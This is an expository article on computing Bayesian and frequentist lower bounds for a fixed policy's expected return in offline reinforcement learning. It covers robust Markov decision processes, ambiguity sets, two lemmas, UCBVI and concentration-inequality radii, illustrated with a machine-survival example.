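# Bayesian and frequentist lower bounds on a policy's return in offline reinforcement learning

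## Lower bounds on a policy's return from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, uses a fixed record of past decisions to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation that can arise. Because it runs no new experiments, it suits medicine, agriculture and robotics, where experiments are too expensive or slow. A best guess at a policy's performance is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy it. A lower bound is more useful. It is a number, computed from the logged data alone, that the policy's true expected return should not fall below.

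Petrik and Russel (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that if the lower bound on a policy's return is low, the people responsible can collect more data, keep their current policy, or add more domain knowledge. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that small model errors accumulate quickly in sequential problems.

A safe lower bound is a number that the policy's true expected return falls below with probability at most δ, where δ is small, such as 0.05. The definition must also specify the source of this probability, which is either chance in the logging of the data (the frequentist reading) or the uncertainty about the environment that remains after seeing the data (the Bayesian reading). In both readings the bound applies to the expected return, so a single run of a policy with a high lower bound can still go badly.

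### The decision process and its value function

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventories. A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and moves the process to a next state at random, according to a vector of transition probabilities p(s, a) with one entry per possible next state. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state. Its discounted return is the expected value of

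r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at every step, that the whole process stops and pays nothing more.

The value function v gives the expected discounted return from each starting state. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · p(s, π(s))·v,

in which p·v is the average of v over next states. In words, the value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next. With the transition probabilities under π stacked into a matrix P, the solution is v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Under the real, unknown transition probabilities this v is the true value function, and averaging it over the starting states gives the true expected return.

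Take a machine with two states, working and broken. Each day the operator can run it at full speed or half speed, and the policy under review always chooses full speed. A working day earns 1, a broken day earns 0, and nobody repairs a broken machine. Let q be the probability that a machine working today still works tomorrow, and set γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation for the broken state gives v(broken) = 0.9 · v(broken), so the value there is 0. For the working state,

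v(working) = 1 + 0.9 · q · v(working), so v(working) = 1 / (1 − 0.9q).

The machine is worth 3.57 at q = 0.8, 5.26 at q = 0.9, and 10 at q = 1.

### Why the estimated model gives no safe bound

The analyst knows the rewards but not q. The obvious thing to do is to estimate q from the log and compute the return as if the estimate were right. Suppose the log holds ten full-speed days that began with a working machine, and suppose the true q is 0.8. The number of machines that survive the day then follows a binomial distribution:

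| Survived, out of 10 | Share of logs | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 2.70 or less | 3.57 |
| 8 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 27% | 5.26 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 11% | 10.00 | 3.57 |

The estimated return is too high for 38% of logs, and for roughly one in nine it is almost three times the true return. Because the return curves upward in q, overestimating q changes the estimated return more than underestimating it by the same amount, so the errors do not cancel. The average estimate over all possible logs is 4.36.

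A longer log brings the estimate of q closer to the true value, but even with thousands of records the estimate is too high about half the time, so it can't serve as a lower bound with a 5% failure rate. In Petrik and Russell's simulations, solving the mean model likewise gave the tightest estimates of any method they tried but no meaningful safety guarantee.

### The worst case over a set of models

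The usual remedy replaces the single estimated model with a set of possible transition probabilities, called an ambiguity set, and takes the worst case over it. (Some authors, including Grand-Clément, call it an uncertainty set.) A common choice for each state and action is a ball around an estimate p̄, which contains every probability vector p whose absolute differences from p̄, summed over next states, total at most some radius ψ. A Markov decision process with an ambiguity set in place of known transition probabilities is called a robust Markov decision process. The idea goes back at least to 1973, but the modern form comes mostly from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the 2005 papers with the first efficient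 implementations of the robust Bellman operator, the central calculation.

For a fixed policy the operator takes any guess v at the value function and returns a new one:

(T̂v)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · min p·v,

where the minimum runs over the ambiguity set for state s and action π(s). The robust value function v̂ is the fixed point, the one vector that the operator leaves unchanged.

In the machine example, a log with nine survivals out of ten and a ball of radius 0.4 allows any q from 0.7 to 1. The radius here is picked by hand; the frequentist and Bayesian methods are ways to choose it properly. Starting from a guess of 0 for both states, the operator produces values of 1, 1.63, 2.03 and 2.28 for the working state, eventually converging to 2.70. This is the value at q = 0.7, which is well below the estimated model's 5.26 and also below the true value of 3.57.

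Two properties make this work, and *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states both for the standard kinds of ambiguity set. The operator is monotone, so raising the guessed value of some states without lowering any others never lowers an output. It is also a contraction, so with γ = 0.9, two guesses that differ by at most 10 in any state give outputs that differ by at most 9. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges to the same fixed point from any starting guess, at a known rate.

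The two properties also show why the fixed point is a lower bound. Let T be the ordinary Bellman operator under the true transition probabilities, and suppose the ambiguity set contains those probabilities.

1. A minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members, so T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state.
2. Since v̂ = T̂v̂, it follows that v̂ ≤ Tv̂.
3. T is monotone, so applying it to both sides gives Tv̂ ≤ T(Tv̂), and so on up the chain.
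4. T is a contraction, so the chain converges to the true value function v. Hence v̂ ≤ v in every state.

This argument doesn't guarantee the bound if the truth lies outside the set. For example, if the true q is 0.65, the machine is worth 2.41, so the bound of 2.70 is too high.

The set does not have to contain the true model, however, because Step 1 compares the two operators only at the vector v̂. Petrik and Russell's lemma assumes only that, in every state, the minimum of p·v̂ over the set does not exceed the true p·v̂. In the machine example, a set containing only q = 0.7 satisfies this condition when the true value is 0.8, so its bound of 2.70 is correct even though the set excludes the true model.

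### Rectangularity

The operator takes its minimum separately for each state and action. This is possible when any admissible choice for one state and action can be combined with any admissible choice for another. An ambiguity set with this property is called rectangular because, in a rectangle, the choice of horizontal coordinate does not restrict the vertical one.

Real uncertainty often has more structure than a rectangular set can represent. One unknown, such as the quality of a batch of steel, may affect what happens in many states at once, and a rectangular set ignores that link. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much this can lower the bound. A process lasts one step and starts in one of two states, each with probability 1/2. Under the policy, the expected reward is 1 − p from the first state and p − 1/2 from the second, where p is the same unknown number between 0 and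 1 in both states. The expected return is therefore 0.25 for every p. A rectangular set lets p differ between the states, so it yields a bound of −0.25 by using p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second, a combination that cannot occur.

The rectangular worst case makes the bound more cautious even when the states are independent, because it puts every state at the bad edge of its own set at the same time. If two independent quantities each have a 5% chance of being that bad, the chance that both are is 0.25%.

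Dropping the links can loosen the bound but keeps it valid, because it only enlarges the set, and a minimum over a larger set is never higher. It also makes the calculation feasible. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even well-behaved convex ones, deciding whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and claims that contractive robust operators do not exist outside the rectangular case. Grand-Clément gives a more exact account, in which the state-by-state minimum can still be defined and still contracts, but its fixed point may lie below the real worst case.

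S-rectangularity is a compromise that separates the states but keeps the actions within each state linked. It reduces the conservatism when a policy randomizes over actions. For a fixed deterministic policy, the links between actions do not help, because only one action per state enters the calculation.

### Priors, posteriors and two kinds of region

Both approaches need a way to turn counts into a set. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities that the analyst chooses before looking at the log. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the log to give the posterior, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

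The simplest prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter per possible next state. Updating it adds to each parameter the number of logged transitions to that state. In an example from Petrik and Russell, the prior has parameters (1, 1, 1), which gives all probability vectors equal density, and the log has 3, 2 and 5 transitions to three states. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (4, 3, 6) and mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), while the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The distribution is more concentrated around its mean when the parameters are larger.

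With a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, records from one state don't affect the estimates for others, so a state without records keeps its prior. Behzadian and colleagues therefore consider hierarchical models, which share information between states, more practical when the log is small compared with the number of states.

A credible region is a set that contains the true model with a stated posterior probability. For the machine with nine survivors out of ten, a Dirichlet(1, 1) prior gives a Dirichlet(10, 2) posterior. Under this posterior, the survival probability lies between 0.7 and 1 with probability 89%, though a different prior would change this figure.

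A confidence region is a set computed from the data, without a prior, by a rule whose sets contain the fixed true model in at least a stated share of repeated datasets. For logs of ten records, the rule "observed survival rate, plus or minus 0.2" gives an interval that contains the true q in at least 77% of logs whatever q is, and in 97% of them if q is 0.8. On the log with nine survivors, this rule gives the same interval, 0.7 to 1. The 77% describes how often the rule's intervals contain q across many logs, not the probability that q lies in this particular interval, which is 89% under this prior.

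### What the data must satisfy

Petrik and Russell assume only that every recorded next state was drawn from the true transition probabilities for the recorded state and action. The actions themselves can come from any source, such as a careful expert, a bad policy or a coin flip. Which actions appear in the log still matters, because a distribution-free method cannot rule out any transition probabilities for a state and action with no records. The worst case there is moving to the worst state with probability 1.

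The assumption also requires, less obviously, that the state description be complete. The current state and action must determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier history. Suppose a mechanic serviced the machines every night while the log was running, but the service was unrecorded and stops when the new policy starts. The survival rate is 0.9 in the log but 0.6 without service. More records of the same kind would tighten the ambiguity set around 0.9 and raise the lower bound towards 5.26, even though a machine's expected return without service is 2.17.

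## What is fixed and what is random in each guarantee

Whether a lower bound turns out to be right depends on two things that nobody knows before the data arrive: the environment, and the log that it will produce. Let P be the true transition probabilities, D the log, and π a policy that somebody chose before looking at D. Let ρ(P) be the expected return of π under P. A method for computing lower bounds takes the log and returns a number L(D), which is right if L(D) ≤ ρ(P). A frequentist guarantee fixes P and puts the probability on D:

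for every P, Pr[ L(D) ≤ ρ(P) given P ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A Bayesian guarantee fixes D and puts the probability on P:

for every D, Pr[ L(D) ≤ ρ(P) given D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In the frequentist formula, P is an unknown constant. The violation rate, which is the share of repeated datasets in which the bound exceeds the true return, must be at most δ for every P, and the guarantee uses no prior. In the Bayesian formula, D is the log the analyst actually has, so L(D) is a fixed number, and the probability comes from the posterior.

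### Neither guarantee implies the other

Suppose the factory buys its machine from a supplier that makes only two kinds. A sound machine survives a full-speed day with probability 0.9, and the policy's value with it is 5.26. A worn machine survives with probability 0.6, and the policy's value is 2.17. The log again covers ten days. The analyst reports one of the two values as a lower bound, which is wrong only if they report 5.26 for a worn machine.

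| Survived, out of 10 | Share of logs if sound | Share of logs if worn | Chance of worn, if 5% of the supplier's machines are | Chance of worn, if 90% of them are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 83% | 16% or more | 97% or more |
| 8 | 19% | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| 9 | 39% | 4% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 14% |

With δ = 5%, a frequentist analyst can report a lower bound of 5.26 after nine or ten survivals and 2.17 otherwise. The bound never exceeds the true return for a sound machine and does so in 4.6% of logs for a worn one, so the guarantee holds for both. If 90% of the supplier's machines are worn and the log shows nine survivals, the analyst reports 5.26, which has a 48% chance of being too high. The frequentist guarantee still holds because most logs from worn machines contain far fewer survivals, but it does not limit the chance of error given this particular log.

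A Bayesian analyst who starts by believing that 5% of machines are worn will also report 5.26 after eight survivals, since the posterior chance of a worn machine is only 3%. The Bayesian guarantee holds for every log under that prior. But if the machine is worn, the Bayesian bound exceeds the true return in 17% of logs, more than three times the stated 5% error rate.

There is a weaker statement that both guarantees do imply. Imagine drawing an environment from a prior and then drawing a log from that environment. Averaging the frequentist inequality over the prior gives

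Pr[ L(D) ≤ ρ(P) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability now covers both draws. The inequality held for every P, so it survives any weighting of them, and the average holds under every prior. Averaging the Bayesian inequality over logs gives the same formula, but only for the prior that produced the posterior.

The frequentist rule overshoots 0.2% of the time when 5% of the machines in the stock are worn, and 4.2% of the time when 90% are. The Bayesian rule overshoots 0.8% of the time in the stock it assumes and 15% of the time in the other.

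Conversely, if a rule's average failure probability stays below δ under every prior, then the rule has the frequentist guarantee, because a prior can put all its weight on any single model.

The two guarantees are easy to confuse. Petrik and Russell define a safe return estimate as one that lies below the true return with probability 1 − δ over P, given D, which is the Bayesian formula. Their theorem about distribution-free confidence regions proves an inequality over D, given P, and concludes that the resulting bound is a safe return estimate. That conclusion does not follow under their definition as written, for the same reason that the nine-survival log can be a bad one. It does follow if "safe" has its frequentist meaning in that theorem, which is presumably what they intended.

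### Lemma A: checking the robust value function

Both guarantees must relate the data, which are single transitions, to the discounted return over a whole run. Let T be the policy's Bellman operator under the true transition probabilities, with fixed point v, and let T̂ be the robust operator, with fixed point v̂.

**Lemma A.** If T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state, then v̂ ≤ v in every state.

The chain of inequalities in the introduction already proves this. Petrik and Russell give a shorter proof. Write P for the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy, and subtract one fixed point from the other:

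v̂ − v = T̂v̂ − Tv ≤ Tv̂ − Tv = γP(v̂ − v).

Moving everything to the left gives (I − γP)(v̂ − v) ≤ 0. The inverse of I − γP is I + γP + γ²P² + …, which has no negative entries, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality and gives v̂ − v ≤ 0.

The same algebra gives the exact size of the gap if one keeps the difference between the two updates instead of dropping it:

v − v̂ = (I − γP)⁻¹(Tv̂ − T̂v̂).

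The bracket on the right is the slack in each state, or how far the robust update lies below the true one. The bound falls below the true return by the discounted sum of this slack along the path the real process takes. A state the policy rarely visits adds little to this gap, even if its ambiguity set is wide.

The formula also limits the error when the lemma's condition fails. If the robust update is too high by at most ε in some states, the lower bound exceeds the true value by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε for γ = 0.9 and 100ε for γ = 0.99.

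### Lemma B: checking the true value function

One can also compare the two operators at the true value function, and the conclusion is the same.

**Lemma B.** If T̂v ≤ Tv in every state, then v̂ ≤ v in every state.

1. Since v is the fixed point of T, the condition amounts to T̂v ≤ v.
2. T̂ is monotone, so applying it to both sides gives T̂(T̂v) ≤ T̂v ≤ v. After any number of applications the result is still no higher than v.
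3. T̂ is a contraction, so these repeated applications converge to v̂. A sequence that never rises above v cannot converge to something above v, hence v̂ ≤ v.

The proof requires only that the operators for ambiguity sets be monotone contractions. It therefore also covers any other operator with those two properties, including one that simply subtracts a penalty from the estimated average.

The condition of lemma A can hold when that of lemma B fails. In a simple example without rewards or discounting, a state leads to x or y with true probability 1/2 each, and its ambiguity set contains only the vector (0.6, 0.4). The true values of x and y are 10 and 8. Both states already have safe bounds, which are their robust values of 5 and 7. The value for x is so low because the log has few records from x. The expected robust value is 5.8 under the vector in the set and 6 under the true probabilities,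 so the condition of lemma A holds. The expected true value is 9.2 under the vector in the set and 9 under the true probabilities, so the condition of lemma B fails. The bound for the original state is 5.8, which is safe because its true value is 9.

With true values of 8 and 10 and robust values of 7 and 5, lemma B's condition holds instead (8.8 is below 9) and lemma A's fails (6.2 is above 6). The bound of 6.2 is again below 9. Either condition is sufficient for the bound to hold, but neither is necessary.

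### Which value function is a constant

The choice between the lemmas depends on which of the two vectors stays put when the probability is taken.

| | Bayesian | Frequentist, policy fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | the log, the ambiguity set, the robust value function v̂ | the true model, the true value function v |
| Random | the true model, the true value function v | the log, the ambiguity set, the robust value function v̂ |
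| Useful lemma | A, which compares the operators at v̂ | B, which compares them at v |
| Enough in each of the S states | Pr[ min p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ given D ] ≥ 1 − δ/S | Pr[ min p·v ≤ p*·v given P ] ≥ 1 − δ/S |

In the last row, p* is the true transition vector for the state and the policy's action, and the minimum is over the ambiguity set. The rewards cancel because they are known and appear on both sides. The δ/S comes from the union bound. If each of S conditions fails with probability at most δ/S, the probability that any fails is at most δ. Petrik and Russell divide by the number of state-action pairs instead, because they also choose the policy, which could include any action.

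For the Bayesian, the ambiguity set and v̂ are fixed once they have been calculated from the log. Only p* is still random, so p*·v̂ is a single random number whose posterior the analyst can simulate. The condition of lemma A is then that the worst case is at or below a low posterior quantile of that number. If the Bayesian used lemma B instead, both sides of the inequality would vary with P, because each candidate model has its own true value function.

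In the frequentist guarantee, P is a constant, and so is v, which depends only on P, the rewards and the policy. For any fixed v, the estimate p̄·v is an average of independent draws, one for each recorded next state, and its expected value is p*·v. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. We can apply it without knowing v because it requires only the range of v's values, which all lie between the smallest and largest rewards, each divided by 1 − γ.

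The frequentist cannot apply the same inequality at v̂, because v̂ is computed from the same log as p̄. For example, suppose a state has 100 equally likely next states and the log contains 100 records from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any vector v with entries between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance, p̄·v exceeds p*·v by at most 0.12 in at least 95% of logs. If the analyst instead picks v after seeing the log, with a 1 for every next state that occurred and a 0 for the rest, the estimated average is exactly 1. But about 37 of the 100 next states will be missing from the log, so the true average is about 0.63 and the error is about 0.37, three times the 0.12 bound.

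A robust value function is rarely such an extreme case, but it depends on the logged data, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed vector does not account for that dependence.

### Inside or outside the probability

The example with 100 next states turns on where the words "for all v" stand. A pointwise guarantee has them outside the probability:

for all v, Pr[ min p·v ≤ p*·v ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A uniform guarantee has them inside:

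Pr[ min p·v ≤ p*·v for all v ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Pointwise and uniform guarantees can both take their probability over logs or over models. When it is over logs, a pointwise guarantee allows a different set of bad logs for each vector, while a uniform guarantee requires a single set of logs, with probability at least 1 − δ, on which it holds for every vector. In the example, each vector has a small error in 95% of logs, but almost every log has some vector with a large error.

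A confidence region or a credible region gives the uniform version of the guarantee. Whenever p* is in the set, the minimum average of v over the set is at most its average under p*, for every v. The converse also holds for closed convex sets, which include the usual balls around an estimate. If p* lies outside such a set, a plane separates it from the set, and some vector v perpendicular to that plane has a higher average under every member of the set than under p*. So such a set contains the true model exactly when its lower bound holds for all value functions at once, whereas Lemmas A and B each require the bound to hold for only one.

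Petrik and Russell use this distinction to argue that confidence regions are more cautious than a Bayesian needs, for two reasons. First, a region allows the value function to depend on the true model, which puts "for all v" inside the probability, but v̂ does not depend on the true model once the log is fixed. Second, a region gives a bound that holds for all policies simultaneously, though the analyst will deploy only one. Dropping the first requirement gives the pointwise formula. Dropping the second leaves a single condition, at the robust value function of the policy that the method returns.

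For a known value function v, an ambiguity set can meet the Bayesian condition with a single vector. Petrik and Russell prove that a set meets the condition if and only if it contains at least one vector p whose average p·v is no higher than the posterior quantile of p*·v.

Their poster gives a small example. A state leads to three others with values 10, 5 and −1, and the posterior for its transition probabilities is Dirichlet(5, 7, 2). The true average value of the next state is below about 5.1 with posterior probability 20%. The probability vector (0.27, 0.50, 0.23) gives an average of 4.97, so an ambiguity set containing only this vector gives a bound that is safe at the 80% level. Yet the posterior probability that the set contains the true model is zero, because a continuous posterior gives no weight to any single point. An ambiguity set that contains the true model with high probability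 is therefore sufficient for a safe bound, but not necessary.

An 80% credible ball around the posterior mean has a radius of about 0.4 in this problem, and its worst case is 3.7. On their poster, Petrik and Russell print a wider gap, 5.8 for the quantile against 2.1 for the credible region, but these figures don't fit the posterior they state. The 5.8 would also not be a correct lower bound here, because the true probabilities on the poster, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), give an average of 5.3, not the 6.3 printed there. After correction, the quantile bound is still higher, but the gap shrinks from 3.7 to about 1.4. As Petrik and Russell acknowledge, a suitable choice of prior can make the benefit of abandoning regions arbitrarily large or small.

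v̂ is not known in advance, because it comes from the ambiguity set, and the right ambiguity set depends on v̂. For any single value function, the best set is everything on the safe side of a plane. Petrik and Russell warn that intersecting these sets over all possible value functions usually fails to give a safe bound. Each additional plane removes part of the set, and that part may include the only vectors that were low enough for some other value function. The intersection would work if the posterior quantile of p*·v had the right curvature as a function of v, but quantiles in general do not.

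Petrik and Russell's own algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), avoids this circularity by trial and error. It guesses a value function, builds a set that is safe for the guess, solves the robust problem to get a new v̂, and checks whether the set is also safe for that v̂. If it isn't, the algorithm adds the new v̂ to its list and builds a set that is safe for everything on the list. The Bayesian guarantee holds however many rounds this takes, because the final v̂ is a function of the log (and of posterior samples, which Petrik and Russell assume are plentiful enough to leave no error) and is therefore constant given the log.

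### Earlier uses of a fixed value function

The frequentist shortcut through lemma B is older than the Bayesian one, but it was developed for different questions. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asked how many samples it takes to estimate the values of an optimal policy. Their learner draws n samples for every state-action pair from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The error in the estimated values depends on how far the estimated transition probabilities P̂ are from the true P.

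For a fixed policy, one can write this error in two equivalent ways. If ṽ is the value function under the estimated model, then

v − ṽ = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P − P̂)ṽ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)v.

The middle expression has the form of lemma A, with the true model in the inverse and the computed value function on the right. The last has the form of lemma B, with the estimated model in the inverse and the true value function on the right. Azar and colleagues use bounds of the lemma B form, with the optimal value function V* in place of v. V* depends only on the true model, so it is fixed, and (P − P̂)V* is a list of ordinary sampling errors, one for each state and action.

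A crude version of their argument applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of those numbers and gives an error proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors. The final version uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of V* at the next state, and lowers the exponent of 1/(1 − γ) from 2 to 1.5. With γ = 0.99, this reduces the error by a factor of ten, or the number of samples needed for the same error by a factor of a hundred.

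The total number of samples in their theorem is of order N log(N/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²), where N is the number of state-action pairs and ε is the permitted error, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound has no further factor for the number of possible next states. Estimating every transition vector accurately would add one, since each vector has as many entries as there are states.

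*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) applied the idea to exploration, where the learner gathers its own data. Its algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), uses values that are too high instead of too low, because overestimating poorly understood actions leads the learner to try them. UCBVI works on episodes of fixed length H, plans in the estimated model, and adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The standard approach at the time, used in UCRL2, put a confidence set around all the transition probabilities. Azar and colleagues point out that the value to be estimated is a single number, while the transition vector for each state and action has S dimensions, one for each possible next state.

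The proof that UCBVI's values are high enough is lemma B turned upside down. It runs backwards from the end of the episode, where all values are zero:

1. Suppose the computed values for step h + 1 are at least as high as the optimal ones.
2. Averaging over next states is monotone, so the estimated average of the computed values is at least the estimated average of the optimal ones.
3. The optimal values are a fixed vector. With high probability, then, the estimated average of the optimal values falls short of their true average by no more than the bonus.
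4. Adding the bonus makes up for the shortfall, so the computed values for step h are high enough as well.

The number of steps is finite, so the argument does not need a contraction. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a 2026 text, follows the same order, starting with the Bellman equations, then the induction hypothesis and then a concentration lemma.

Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Once the learner has run long enough, the regret bound for the simpler version of UCBVI has a factor of √S, where S is the number of states, instead of the factor of S in the earlier bound. With 100 states, this factor is 10 instead of 100.

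Some dependence on S remains, and Azar and colleagues explain where it comes from. The proof that the optimistic values are valid uses only the fixed vector V*. The proof that they are not much too high also involves the computed values, which depend on the data, so the difference between computed and optimal values needs separate treatment. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyzes the same algorithm with two error terms, 2√(log(2SAHT/δ)/n) and 8√(S·log(2SAHT/δ)/n), where A is the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The larger term has the extra √S that usually appears when a bound must cover all value functions at once. With 100 states, it is 40 times the smaller term.

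Lower bounds also benefit from treating validity and tightness separately. A frequentist lower bound for a fixed policy has to account for only one fixed vector to be valid. An analyst can use a valid bound without knowing how far it lies below the policy's true return.

### Does the Bayesian method fail for frequentists?

In the published version of their paper, Petrik and Russell say their approach "does not work when frequentist guarantees are required." They reason that in the Bayesian setting v̂ is a constant and the true value function is random, and that confidence regions are designed to be robust to a random quantity.

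The remark is correct for RSVF. Because v̂ changes from one log to the next, a condition that holds at each fixed vector may fail at v̂. Even if v̂ were known beforehand, RSVF could still fail because it gets its probabilities from a posterior, which can put high probability on the wrong environment when the true one was unlikely under the prior. The analyst who expected 5% of machines to be worn had only two possible returns to choose between, so v̂ caused no difficulty, but the analyst still overshot for worn machines in 17% of logs.

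It would be a mistake, though, to read the remark as meaning that frequentists are stuck with confidence regions. If the policy was fixed in advance, the true value function is the constant, and lemma B lets the frequentist work with that one vector. A penalty is all it takes:

(T̂v)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ(p̄·v − b(s)).

This operator is a monotone contraction, and its fixed point is the value function of the estimated model with each reward lowered by γb(s). The condition of lemma B becomes p̄·v − p*·v ≤ b(s), so the penalty in each state must be at least as large as any overestimate, from the logged data, of the average of one fixed vector v. The penalty depends on the number of states only logarithmically, through the union bound, whereas the radius of the usual confidence region grows roughly with the square root of that number.

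The machine from the introduction shows how exact this is. Suppose the true survival probability is 0.8, so a working machine is worth 3.57, and the log contains nine survivals out of ten. At the true value function, the average next-state value estimated from the log is then too high by (0.9 − 0.8) × 3.57, or about 0.36. The broken state needs no penalty because a broken machine is known to stay broken. With a penalty of b = 0.5 in the working state, the bound is (1 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.81) = 2.89, which is safely below the true value. With b = 0.3 it is 3.84, which is too high. The bound equals the true value when b matches the overestimate of about 0.36.

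The frequentist shortcut, unlike the Bayesian one, requires that the policy be chosen without using the log. If the analyst uses the log to pick the policy, the chosen policy's true value function varies from log to log, so there is no fixed vector to check. UCBVI avoids this problem because an upper bound on V* is also an upper bound on the value of every policy, including the one the learner picks. A lower bound on V* may exceed the chosen policy's value, since that policy may be much worse than the best one.

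## Computing a frequentist lower bound

Start with a policy π that somebody chose before the log existed, and a permitted failure probability δ. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each state s, collect the records in which the logged action was π(s). Let n be their number and p̄ the share of them that led to each next state.
2. Choose a radius ψ from n, δ and the number of states S.
3. Solve the robust Bellman equation for π, using the ball of radius ψ around p̄ as the ambiguity set in each state.
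4. Average the robust value function over the starting states and report the result.

Records of other actions are not used. A state without records gets radius 2, the largest possible distance between two probability vectors, so its ball contains every probability vector.

Step 3 takes little computation. An analyst can find the minimum over a ball by sorting the next states by value, taking a total probability of ψ/2 away from the best ones, highest first, and giving it all to the worst one. The amount is ψ/2 because the distance counts both the loss and the gain. If the first guess is the lowest possible value in every state, each update raises the values towards v̂ without passing it, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 66 updates bring every value to within 0.01 of v̂.

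The guarantee comes from step 2. The machine has only one unknown number, q, so its lower limit can be computed exactly. If q were 0.61, nine or more survivals in ten days would happen in 5% of logs. The 95% lower limit for q after nine survivals is therefore 0.61, and the bound on the return is 2.20. With more than two possible next states, the unknown is a vector, and the usual tool is a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's.

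### A radius for the whole transition vector

The standard radius, from a 2003 report by Weissman and colleagues, makes each ball a confidence region for the true vector p*. Petrik and Russell give an elementary proof of a slightly coarser version.

1. For a set Q of next states, let p̄(Q) and p*(Q) be its estimated and true probability. The distance between the two vectors is twice the largest value of p̄(Q) − p*(Q). The largest value occurs when Q holds exactly the states whose probability the log overestimates. Both vectors sum to 1, so the overestimates and the underestimates each make up half of the distance.
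2. For one fixed Q, p̄(Q) is the share of n independent records that landed in Q. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds p*(Q) by ψ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2).
3. Nobody knows in advance which Q will be the worst, so the inequality has to hold for all of them. There are 2^S subsets of S states. The empty set and the full set have no error, which leaves 2^S − 2. By the union bound, the distance reaches ψ with probability at most (2^S − 2)·exp(−nψ²/2).
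4. Setting this equal to δ/S, one share of the failure probability for each state, gives

ψ = √( 2 ln( S(2^S − 2)/δ ) / n ).

With S = 20, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 19.85 and the radius is 0.63. In the worst case, 31.5% of the probability can therefore move to the worst state. The subsets contribute 13.86 of the 19.85. Their contribution grows in proportion to S, so the number of records needed for a given radius grows roughly in proportion to S too.

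*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates the original theorem, which gives a smaller radius when one next state dominates. If one next state has probability 0.9, for instance, the radius shrinks by about 15%. The analyst can't simply use this smaller radius, because it depends on the unknown p*. The paper's own bound helps when a state has far more possible next states than records. With 1,000 states and 100 records, it gives a radius of about 1.23, while the formula above gives 3.75, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 2.

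### A smaller radius for one value function

Lemma B compares the two updates only at the true value function v, and a much smaller ball is enough for that:

ψ = √( 2 ln(S/δ) / n ).

The radius no longer contains the factor 2^S − 2. With the same 20 states and 100 records, it is 0.35 instead of 0.63. Shrinking the larger ball to a radius of 0.35 would take 331 records per state.

The proof ranks the next states by their true value. The analyst doesn't know this ranking, but it is the same for every log. For a threshold t, let F(t) be the true probability that the next state is worth at most t, and F̂(t) the corresponding share of the log. By the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, the probability that F exceeds F̂ by more than ε at one or more thresholds is at most exp(−2nε²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single threshold chosen beforehand, so covering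 every threshold doesn't loosen the bound.

1. Take the estimated vector and move ψ/2 from the best next states to the worst. The share at or below every threshold rises by ψ/2, or to 1 if there is less room than that.
2. Apply the inequality with ε = ψ/2. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nψ²/2), F is nowhere above the shifted share.
3. The shifted vector then puts at least as much probability at or below every threshold as p* does, so its average value is no higher than p*·v.
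4. The shifted vector lies in the ball, so the minimum over the ball is no higher than p*·v either.

Setting exp(−nψ²/2) equal to δ/S and solving for ψ gives the radius. By the union bound, the condition of lemma B holds in all S states with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case v̂ ≤ v.

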